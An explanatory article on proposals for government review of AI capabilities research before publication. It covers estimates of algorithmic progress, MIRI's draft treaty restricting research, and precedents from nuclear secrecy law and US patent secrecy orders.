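# Government review of AI capabilities research before publication

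## What prepublication review would mean for AI research

Under prepublication review, researchers must show a paper or piece of code to an authority that can delay, change or forbid it before release. Governments have tried versions of this in nuclear physics, cryptography and parts of the life sciences. For artificial intelligence it is still a proposal. It would apply to capabilities research, which is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computation. Researchers publish much of this work freely, usually as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. People who want a check on publication, including the drafters of a treaty that would ban publishing some AI research outright, think that open papers make dangerous systems available to more people, sooner. Critics doubt that any office could tell the harmful papers from the rest.

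### What is in a capabilities paper

A typical paper describes a change in how developers build or train a model, then reports how well the model scores with and without the change and whether the benefit holds as the model grows. It also gives equations or pseudocode (the steps of a program in near-plain language), the settings used, and sometimes the full code or the trained model. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranked releases by how much they give outsiders, from the idea alone, through pseudocode, a detailed paper and trained models, up to source code and a ready-made product. He reasoned that outsiders need more expertise when researchers share less. The ranking works well for the applications he had in mind, which were ones people could abuse, such as generators of fake text. It works less well for a method that saves computation, because the idea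 can be nearly all of the value.

Take an example from 2022. Developers have to split a training budget between a larger model and more text for it to learn from, and the common advice, from a 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers, favoured the larger model. A team at DeepMind then published tests of its model Chinchilla which showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the saving at about 3.7× for the training budgets of 2023. A company that had planned a run on 10,000 chips could, after reading the paper, get an equally good model from about 2,700. Or it could keep all 10,000 and build what would have taken 37,000 the week before. So could every other reader, and all they needed was one sentence. (The figure assumes that developers really had followed the older advice, which for many models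 nobody outside knows.)

Few AI papers save much computing power. When Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with one component swapped at a time, most of the refinements they tried saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the whole set gave a gain of 7.9×, not the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the individual gains. The main exception was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM networks grew with the size of the training run, from 29× in the more demanding comparison to about 77× at the scale of 2017 training runs and, by extrapolation, 352× at the scale of 2023. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, objects that extrapolations like this go about five orders of magnitude beyond the small experiments they are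 based on.

If the pattern holds, reviewers would have trouble judging a method's importance. It can look minor in the small tests that a manuscript reports but turn out to matter a great deal in a large run, after the paper has been published.

### How fast the methods improve

Algorithmic progress means gains in AI that come from better methods and data rather than from more chips. Researchers usually state it as the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed result falls each year. Most writers repeat a figure of 3×, from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment for governments, also relies on a 2024 study and gives 2× to 6×. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4×, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures alongside his. Other recent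 estimates vary much more widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and fitted the line C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is the computation used to train it, k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated that b rises by 0.297 a year and that k is 0.168, so the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), about 6×, each year. This result is very sensitive to k, which they could estimate only from three families of Meta's Llama models. Using one family alone gives a yearly factor of 4×, and using another gives 20×.

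The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. MIRI fits a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training computation for their ability. Such lines rest on a handful of models and can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar scores and roughly a fifth of the training computation. According to the Epoch AI essay, that pair alone implies a yearly gain of 5 to the twelfth power, or about 244 million.

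*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four growth rate estimates and gives half the weight to the falling cost of running a model, rather than training one. The four rates differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in computation for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains they could trace to particular innovations, 2012–2023 | about 2.1× |
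| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled | about 2.5× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Figure from a 2024 study | 2× to 6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on one capability scale | about 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| Epoch AI | The author's best guess, with later training stages included | about 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Most efficient models of 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

This spread comes partly from disagreement over what to count and partly from missing information, since companies rarely disclose how much computation they used. The Epoch essay's author admits that the 10× estimate might change from day to day, and suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data, including text that larger models write for smaller ones. That would be a problem for prepublication review, because much of the field's progress would then depend on datasets that no paper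 describes in full.

### Why some people look beyond chips

Most existing and proposed limits on AI work through hardware. Governments restrict the sale of advanced chips, or would monitor the large data centres where companies train the biggest models. Algorithmic progress weakens both because it reduces the number of chips needed to train a given model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a simple example: if algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, a training run that would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 takes about 1,000 in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60×. In its extreme case, monitoring data centres would no longer work because someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

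A different worry concerns AI systems that do AI research. Tadepalli models a "software-driven intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. This requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough, and each doubling of cumulative research effort to at least double the efficiency of the AI doing the work. To test the second condition, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year in logarithms) by that of research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07, just over the threshold of 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. The rate of this algorithmic progress therefore affects the result more than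 any other input, and it is also the input on which published estimates disagree most.

Other evidence favours the chip controls. If the best methods help mainly in very large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues find, then a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress too, and a published method helps the owner of a giant data centre more than an individual reader. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that computation at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while the methods that all developers share improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Differences between developers reached 61-fold. Some of that gap is know-how that companies kept to themselves and would not have published, so prepublication review would not affect it. Review would also not affect an intelligence explosion inside a single company, because the company would not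 need to publish anything.

### Four controls that people confuse

Suppose a university group writes a paper on a training method that halves the computation needed for a given result. Under manuscript review, the group must send the paper to a government office and wait for a decision before publishing. The office judges only that paper, and may approve it, reject it, or approve it with a section removed.

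When a government classifies information on a subject, anyone the rule binds must keep it secret in papers, lectures and private conversations. They can break the rule without submitting anything for review. The rule usually binds officials and contractors, but US law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it.

An export licence is permission to send controlled technology abroad or, under US rules, to share it with a foreign national within the United States. Export controls focus on who receives the technology. The US rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, so they do not apply to a university group that plans to publish its method.

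In testing before release, examiners get access to a finished model. They might try to make it find security flaws in software or help with a dangerous pathogen, and they do not need to learn how the company trained it. The United States has an arrangement of this kind. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, an executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The testing framework is confidential. Participation is voluntary, though Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The arrangement would not apply to the university group, which has no model to release.

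Testers can observe what a model does, but a manuscript reviewer has to predict what other people will build from an idea, possibly years later and with an unknown amount of hardware. A company can often withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can withdraw a published paper or open weights, the trained parameters that some developers release for anyone to download.

Manuscript review also raises legal problems over free speech. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional and require the government to justify them.

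### Whether any government requires it now

As of late 2026, no government appears to require AI researchers in general to get official approval before they publish, but narrower requirements exist. People with security clearances commonly have to show their agency what they write, and some research contracts carry similar terms. Particular institutes may also be under unpublished instructions that outsiders would be unlikely to hear about.

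People who want to slow automated AI research by other means have not taken up prepublication review either. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "pacing" such research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded with 23 recommendations, none of which was a review of papers. They included tighter chip controls, a larger budget for the government's AI testing centre, and technology to verify international agreements.

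### Five questions for any review scheme

Anyone writing a nuclear secrecy law or an AI treaty has to settle the same five issues, even though the two documents have little in common.

1. What does the rule cover? A definition broad enough to catch the next Chinchilla would also catch a great many papers that save ten per cent or nothing. A narrow one depends on somebody knowing beforehand which methods will matter on a large run.
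2. Who must submit? The duty can fall on authors, on their employers, on whoever paid for the work, or on the journal. Preprints bypass the journal, which used to be the easiest place for a checkpoint.
3. Who decides, and how fast? If methods improve 3× a year, the rest of the field becomes about 1.7× more efficient during a six-month review. At 10× a year the figure is more than 3×, and a slow yes comes close to a no.
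4. What is the penalty? It may be a lost grant or a prison term. A harsh penalty on a vague rule tends to produce a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful work because they fear the rule.
5. Can people find the knowledge elsewhere? A foreign group, a company or a second team down the road may already have it. Review then costs the authors their publication and buys only a delay, and whether the delay is worth having depends a good deal on which row of the table above one believes.

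## The draft treaty that would ban publishing some AI research

The most explicit proposal to block the publication of AI papers is part of a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on technical governance at MIRI, published it in November 2025. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They think it could plausibly wipe out humanity, and they want governments to postpone it until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades. They say the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

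The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Most of the draft deals with hardware. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computation) and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took four to five times as much computation as the upper limit would allow.

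### Why the drafters want to restrict research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for doing it anyway. The first is that better methods weaken chip controls. If methods become 3× more efficient each year, as estimated in 2024, a job that fills 16 H100s now would fit on one in about two and a half years, and eventually home computers would become dangerous. The drafters doubt anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

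Some improvements also arrive all at once. By the same estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, close to two years of ordinary progress, and Gundlach and colleagues have since put the saving much higher. A jump like that could undermine the agreement with little warning. Finally, researchers might find a route to advanced AI that does not use deep learning and needs so little hardware that the chip rules would not catch it.

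The workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) supports the first of these arguments from MIRI's draft, concluding that a cap on computation would not by itself pause AI.

### What Article VIII forbids

Article VIII applies only to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make it harder to verify that countries are complying. It lists four kinds of Restricted Research:

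- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" its capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop it
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, if they would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to stay under the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
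- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft treaty would still allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

A Research Controls division within the Coalition Technical Body would then sort all Restricted Research into Controlled and Banned. The article contains no test for telling the two apart. The division, to which every member country sends a representative, would interpret the boundary, answer researchers' questions and revise the boundary as conditions change.

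Countries would have to monitor Controlled work on their territory and make it available to the division for review. Each government would have to decide whether authors, universities or companies hand over the manuscripts. Article VIII sets no deadline for the review and leaves open whether authors may publish in the meantime.

The rules for banned research are simpler. Governments may not do it and must prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing it. They also may not assist, encourage or share it, and the article's examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The list is long to stop anyone from splitting a project between countries, with a company in one, its employee in another and the chips in a third. For banned topics, the rule is closer to classification than to manuscript review.

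### The earlier and wider version

MIRI's draft exists in two versions, the November paper and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The website's draft is undated but very probably older. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher described a draft treaty that limited unmonitored clusters to eight H100s, and mentioned that a paper was coming. The website's draft raises the limit to 16, and the paper keeps that number. The website's draft would also create an International Superintelligence Agency. The paper replaces this agency with the Coalition Technical Body but still uses the old name in its commentary on chip monitoring.

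The older rule is much broader. Under *Article VIII* on the book's site, Restricted Research includes any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models that would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Those methods include model architectures, training algorithms, the selection and generation of data, and tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for a model to read. Techniques that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as better prompts, are not covered. The article also restricts all research into approaches to AI other than machine learning, regardless of the results.

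If Anyone Builds It also gives the agency's head an emergency power to change the boundaries of Restricted Research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, so a legal paper could become illegal within a day. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a 15-member council approved it.

The words "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically" and the exemption for applied research make the later version narrower. But its drafters' notes still describe something like the wider rule. In them, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, including better ways of running finished models. An official who followed the notes would stop many papers that the article itself seems to permit.

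### A paper that halves the cost of training

Suppose the university group described earlier tested its method, which halves the computation needed for a given result, on small language models using eight H100s, too few for the chip rules to apply. The group now wants to post a preprint.

The website's draft would clearly restrict the paper, even if the method saved only 5%. The group would only have to find out whether the paper was Controlled or Banned.

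Under the November text, the answer depends on what "dramatically reduce" means. If methods improve 3× a year, a halving equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. Most of the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less compute, so this is a big result for one paper, though far short of the Transformer. The official would then have to decide whether the method would "materially advance toward ASI", which nobody has a way to measure. One halving makes a run at the 10²⁴ limit as good as a run of 2 × 10²⁴ used to be, but the drafters say that nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce dangerous capabilities.

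A lenient official would undermine the drafters' main argument for the ban, because most of the steady 3× yearly gain probably comes from work that nobody would call dramatic. Ten papers that each save a sixth of the computation would together give a sixfold gain if the savings multiplied fully, though in practice they often overlap. A strict official would in effect bring back the older draft. Both would be judging from tests on eight chips, which may not show whether the benefit grows or disappears in a large run.

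Other invented papers fare differently under the two versions.

| Invented paper | Book-site draft | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement that saves 5% of training computation | Restricted | Probably unrestricted |
| Way to train one model across many small clusters | Restricted | Restricted if it would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities |
| Approach to AI that uses no machine learning | Restricted | Restricted only if it would materially advance toward ASI |
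| Better prompts for a finished model | Unrestricted | Outside the listed categories, but the notes mention ways of running models |
| Model that reads medical scans | Unrestricted, unless its method would also improve frontier models | Unrestricted and encouraged |

If the division classified the halving method as Banned, the group would already have discovered it. For such cases, Article IX requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries". The drafters suggest borrowing from the US Department of Energy's procedures for sensitive data.

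### How the coalition would check

Article IX would have each country assign a domestic agency to know the researchers who work near the restricted areas, tell them where the boundaries lie and penalise violations. It suggests three methods for international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, with someone from the researcher's own government overseeing. The division could track where these people are employed (the website's draft adds their "whereabouts"). The United States and China could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to develop frontier AI.

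None of the three involves reading manuscripts. Separately, inspectors would confirm that developers use only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

The drafters think monitoring people could work because there are few of them. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the group that matters most numbers a few hundred. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. These larger numbers matter more for a rule about publication, since anyone with a good idea can write a paper.

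Each country would choose its own penalties, as long as they were proportionate and strong enough to deter. The drafters expect some would have to be severe. They cite the fines and prison terms in the US nuclear secrecy law of 1946, and in a footnote they raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of ASI as a crime against humanity. They also mention paying researchers to do other work, as Western governments did with Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

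In the August 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". He was particularly worried that AI systems might take over AI research, because a government could then no longer check on a project by following its scientists.

### Precedents and objections

The drafters cite as precedents for Article VIII the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons information, secrecy orders on patents, the licences that American organisations need before sharing controlled technology with foreigners, and past American controls on cryptography. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed to limits on experiments with recombinant DNA. The legal examples are all American, and the drafters acknowledge that no court has settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. Scher,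 who claimed in his talk that a ban on AI research is "only a little crazy", offered such cases as evidence that governments have done similar things before, but warned against concluding that a ban would be easy.

Any American law to carry out the agreement would run into the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, studied a domestic scheme in which government agencies could classify AI research done outside government, with penalties for publication like those for other classified information. They conclude that this would be a "classic prior restraint". To defend it, the government would have to show that a publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government would struggle to meet this test for the halving paper, because the paper would cause no immediate harm and any disaster would depend on what other people later built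 from it. Mark and Scher think the outcome may depend on persuading a court that misaligned AI meets the test. They expect the government to need a new law from Congress, but they still call research classification a sound policy.

Another objection is that governments would abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen, but answer that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near. It is weaker for anyone who thinks superintelligence is decades away or may never come, because the surveillance would start now and the danger might never arrive.

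Countries that do not join are another problem. The drafters estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. Authors in a country outside the agreement could publish the halving method, and readers inside would have it the same day. The draft calls for pressure on such countries, beginning with export controls and sanctions and going as far as measures to disrupt their projects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt about plans like this, noting that international control of AI faces some of the obstacles that held back control of atomic energy. The paper accepts that better algorithms will probably let people build ASI on widely available hardware in the long run, but concludes that steering AI's development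 may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities.

### The 2026 follow-up

The IASEAI conference, a meeting on AI safety and ethics, published Scher and colleagues' agreement in its proceedings in July 2026. By then Scher had written a sequel about enforcement, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). It lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research but deliberately leaves aside which research to forbid, so "dramatically" and "materially" are still undefined.

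The sequel fills in part of the review procedure. High-risk organisations and researchers, meaning those whose permitted work resembles banned work or who have the skills and equipment to do banned work, would submit their results to the authorities before publication. Automated classifiers could speed up the review. People in these groups could no longer develop code in public repositories, as many computer scientists now do. Researchers outside the high-risk groups would apparently not have to submit anything, so the university group could escape review until its method worked.

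Scher ranks prepublication review eighth in priority among twelve measures for known organisations, behind automated code checks, resident auditors and monitoring software on employees' computers. The low ranking makes sense because manuscript review can catch honest mistakes, but someone running a secret project would not submit a paper. Advance registration of research plans, another measure on the list, has the same limitation, and Scher says it would mainly prevent accidental violations. He also notes that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to.

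A harder problem is that much of the research needs little equipment. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The treaty would leave clusters up to twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Testing a method at full scale takes much more hardware and is easier to detect, but once a paper is published, anyone with a large cluster can scale up the method.

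Scher expects the restrictions to rely heavily on criminal penalties. He informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also expects AI systems to be doing a large share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He warns that governments could use some of his 28 measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

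### Other proposals to limit AI publication

*The Closing Window* adopts the outline of MIRI's plan, including limits on research that raises general-purpose capabilities or makes distributed training easier. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes limits on publishing training algorithms and runtime improvements among its long-term policies. Like MIRI, it expects training to become too cheap for chip tracking to work, perhaps a few thousand dollars for a potentially superintelligent model. The group says limits on publishing dangerous research have worked well elsewhere. It does not define which algorithms it means, so the proposal is more a general aim than a specific rule.

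An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposes banning AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that reduces the computation, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that improves its capabilities. This definition omits the word "dramatically", so it would cover both the halving paper and a paper that saved 5%.

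Miotti's proposal, however, would allow such advances and their publication. Member countries would meet at least once a year and lower the limits as methods improved. After the halving paper, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to 5 × 10²³ to have the same effect. Officials would not need to judge manuscripts, and publication would help them see how far to lower the limit. But if methods improve 3× a year, the upper limit would reach 10²¹ in a little over six years. Eight H100s running at full speed can do that much computation in about a day and a half.

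## Nuclear secrets and secret patents

The precedents MIRI cites for its draft treaty include two laws that reach deep into private research. The "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons information dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Congress kept the rule when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. Both are still in force. The government has invoked the first in court against a magazine, and an economist has measured how secrecy orders like those issued under the second affected later invention.

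### Information that is secret from birth

The nuclear rule began as a practice of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, everything the project learned about atomic energy was "born classified", and officials gave little thought to principles for releasing it until the war was almost over. Congress then kept the practice in peacetime law. The Atomic Energy Act calls the protected information Restricted Data, which covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy.

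The definition makes no exception for people outside government. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home, without a clearance or a grant, already holds a secret. She has no duty to submit it to anyone, but she commits a crime if she passes it on with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. The definition also goes by subject, so nobody has to judge how important her result is, whereas the treaty's phrase "dramatically reduce" would require that judgement for every paper.

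Information stops being Restricted Data only when officials release it. The Act gave this job to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and the Department of Energy now does it. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, officials must decide whether publication would create "undue risk to the common defense and security". For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles any dispute between the two departments. The 1946 test was stricter and allowed release only if it would not harm defence and security at all, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A summary of declassification policies for the different categories of classified information*. Since 1954 officials have been able to accept a small risk. Under a separate section, the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, they must also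 encourage the spread of scientific information as far as security allows.

Someone who breaks the rule faces a fine and prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids the disclosure before it happens. It sought one against a magazine in 1979.

### The H-bomb article

*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. He called the article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The magazine maintained that any diligent reader could have found the same facts in public sources, and its editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that government secrecy gave the country no real security. On February 27 the managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. No law required this, so he had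 in effect volunteered for prepublication review.

Two days later, the department's general counsel called to say that the article contained Restricted Data and asked the magazine not to publish it. The next day, an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. A federal trial judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication the following day.

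On March 26 Warren heard the arguments and proposed a compromise suggested by the Federation of American Scientists. Two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a chairman would try to agree on cuts to the article within ten days. The parties did not settle, and he issued a preliminary injunction, which keeps things as they are until a trial. To get the injunction, the government had to show only that it would probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

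The main factual dispute was over what public sources contained. The government conceded that some of the information was already public, but argued that facts that are harmless separately can become secret when combined. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist of the wartime bomb project, swore that he knew of no public source for the design concepts. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public realm, and also gave weight to Morland's skill in telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

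Warren thought the article might let a medium-sized country skip "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a construction manual. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. His example of a blind alley was a French team in the late 1930s that did not fully account for neutrons from one fission setting off further fissions. No physicist noticed the oversight for about a year.

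Warren relied on *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court said that a government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. He decided that the design of a hydrogen bomb was the modern equivalent. He also considered the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the H-bomb article met the test that two justices had set in that case, which was grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He added that the Pentagon Papers were history, that the government had given no convincing reason to suppress them, and that only the H-bomb case involved a specific statute passed by Congress.

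Finally, Warren reasoned that a later court could correct the error if he wrongly silenced the magazine, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. This reasoning would carry over easily to superintelligence, which is both a strength and a weakness, because anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody can use it against almost any paper. Warren, by contrast, was dealing with a weapon that was known to work, and he had sworn evidence about what it would take to build one.

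The injunction did not keep the secret for long. When the magazine asked Warren to lift it, he gave a secret written answer that the defendants could not read. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* reports that physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory, wrote to Senator John Glenn and identified published sources that revealed the design. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the secret in a letter to another senator, which one newspaper printed and several others threatened to print.

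The government then dropped the case. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* on October 1, 1979, and Morland's article appeared in November.

Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court has decided whether Congress may make secret what a private person works out alone, whether a collection of public facts can be Restricted Data, or whether a specific statute makes a prior restraint easier to defend. The only ruling is a preliminary one by the trial judge, Warren, which other courts are free to ignore. A government defending a ban on AI papers would probably still quote his finding that merely speeding up other countries' weapons programmes would do the United States "direct, immediate" damage. By that reasoning, publishing a training method could do such damage before anybody built something with it.

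### Patents under secrecy orders

An American patent application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the description normally becomes public, which is a problem when the invention is a weapon. Congress first allowed the Patent Office to keep applications secret during the First World War, revived the power in 1940, and made it permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

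According to Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), screeners at the Patent Office compare every application with a list of sensitive subjects and pass the matches to defence or other agencies. If an agency finds that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the office issues a secrecy order, which delays the patent and forbids anyone who knows of the invention to reveal it. The current list is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes AI training methods. The most recent version they can read, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable rafts alongside chemical weapons.

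Secrecy orders come in three types, according to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025). One controls disclosures that would break export law, another applies the ordinary rules for classified material, and a general order covers everything else. Each lasts a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times, a year at a time, by stating that the national interest still requires it. Most last much longer. The Patent Office issued 674 new orders in the five fiscal years to September 2024 and had 6,471 in force at the end of that period, according to its counts reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. At least 5,797 of the orders in force, or nearly nine in ten, were therefore more than five years old.

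| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 (secondary sources) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The 2025 row is less certain. Its total appears in *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since its stated date, and in *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders. The row's figures are arithmetically consistent with the 2024 total.

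In 2024 the Navy requested 168 of the new secrecy orders on patent applications, the Air Force 113, the National Security Agency two and the Energy Department one. The National Security Agency's orders on cryptographers in the 1970s are better known. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that about 50 of some 600,000 applications a year end in an order. That is closer to the 2020 rate than to the 2024 rate, which was about one in 1,700. A few dozen of the roughly 10,000 people in the patent office work on secrecy orders.

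An inventor who breaks a secrecy order can lose the patent, be fined and go to prison. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but they may not know why the agency wanted the order, which makes an appeal hard to win. The law lets them claim compensation from the agency, a right that a House committee called "more illusory than real" in 1980. Few have gone to court. Nestor argues that the orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints. Nestor also argues that inventors can hardly get a judge to consider this, because the case involves secrets while the order lasts and may become moot once the agency lifts it.

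For AI papers, the more serious gap is that a secrecy order requires a patent application. Since 2013 the law has also made it easier for inventors to publish first and apply within a year. A university group could post its training method as a preprint in January and file in June, when an order would be useless. If the group never filed, the Patent Office could not issue an order at all.

### What wartime secrecy did to later invention

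The best evidence on the harm such orders do comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued them for about one application in 25. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders, and identifies 8,475 of them in the files of three wartime agencies. They covered many fields, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Among the patent classes Gross examined, nuclear reactions had the highest share of applications under order, at three-quarters, followed by cryptography at 45 per cent. Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of the main analysis because officials kept them secret after the war.

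Patent examiners forwarded anything that seemed related to defence to a special committee, where four agencies reviewed it. A recommendation from any one agency was enough for a secrecy order, which could not be appealed, and all four had to agree to lift it. In November 1945, the patent office cancelled nearly all the orders at once, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only months.

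Gross first used this difference to study the firms themselves. For each increase of ten percentage points in the share of a firm's wartime applications in a field that were made secret, its chance of patenting anything in that field in 1946–50 fell by about 2.7 points, compared with its record before the war. For firms with fewer than 20 earlier patents, the fall was about 6.7 points. The effect lasted through 1960, the end of the study. Firms with wartime government research contracts showed no clear effect, presumably because they had a customer for inventions they could not sell openly. Some of the decline may have come from firms that kept inventing but stopped filing patents. Gross doubts this explains most of it, since large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

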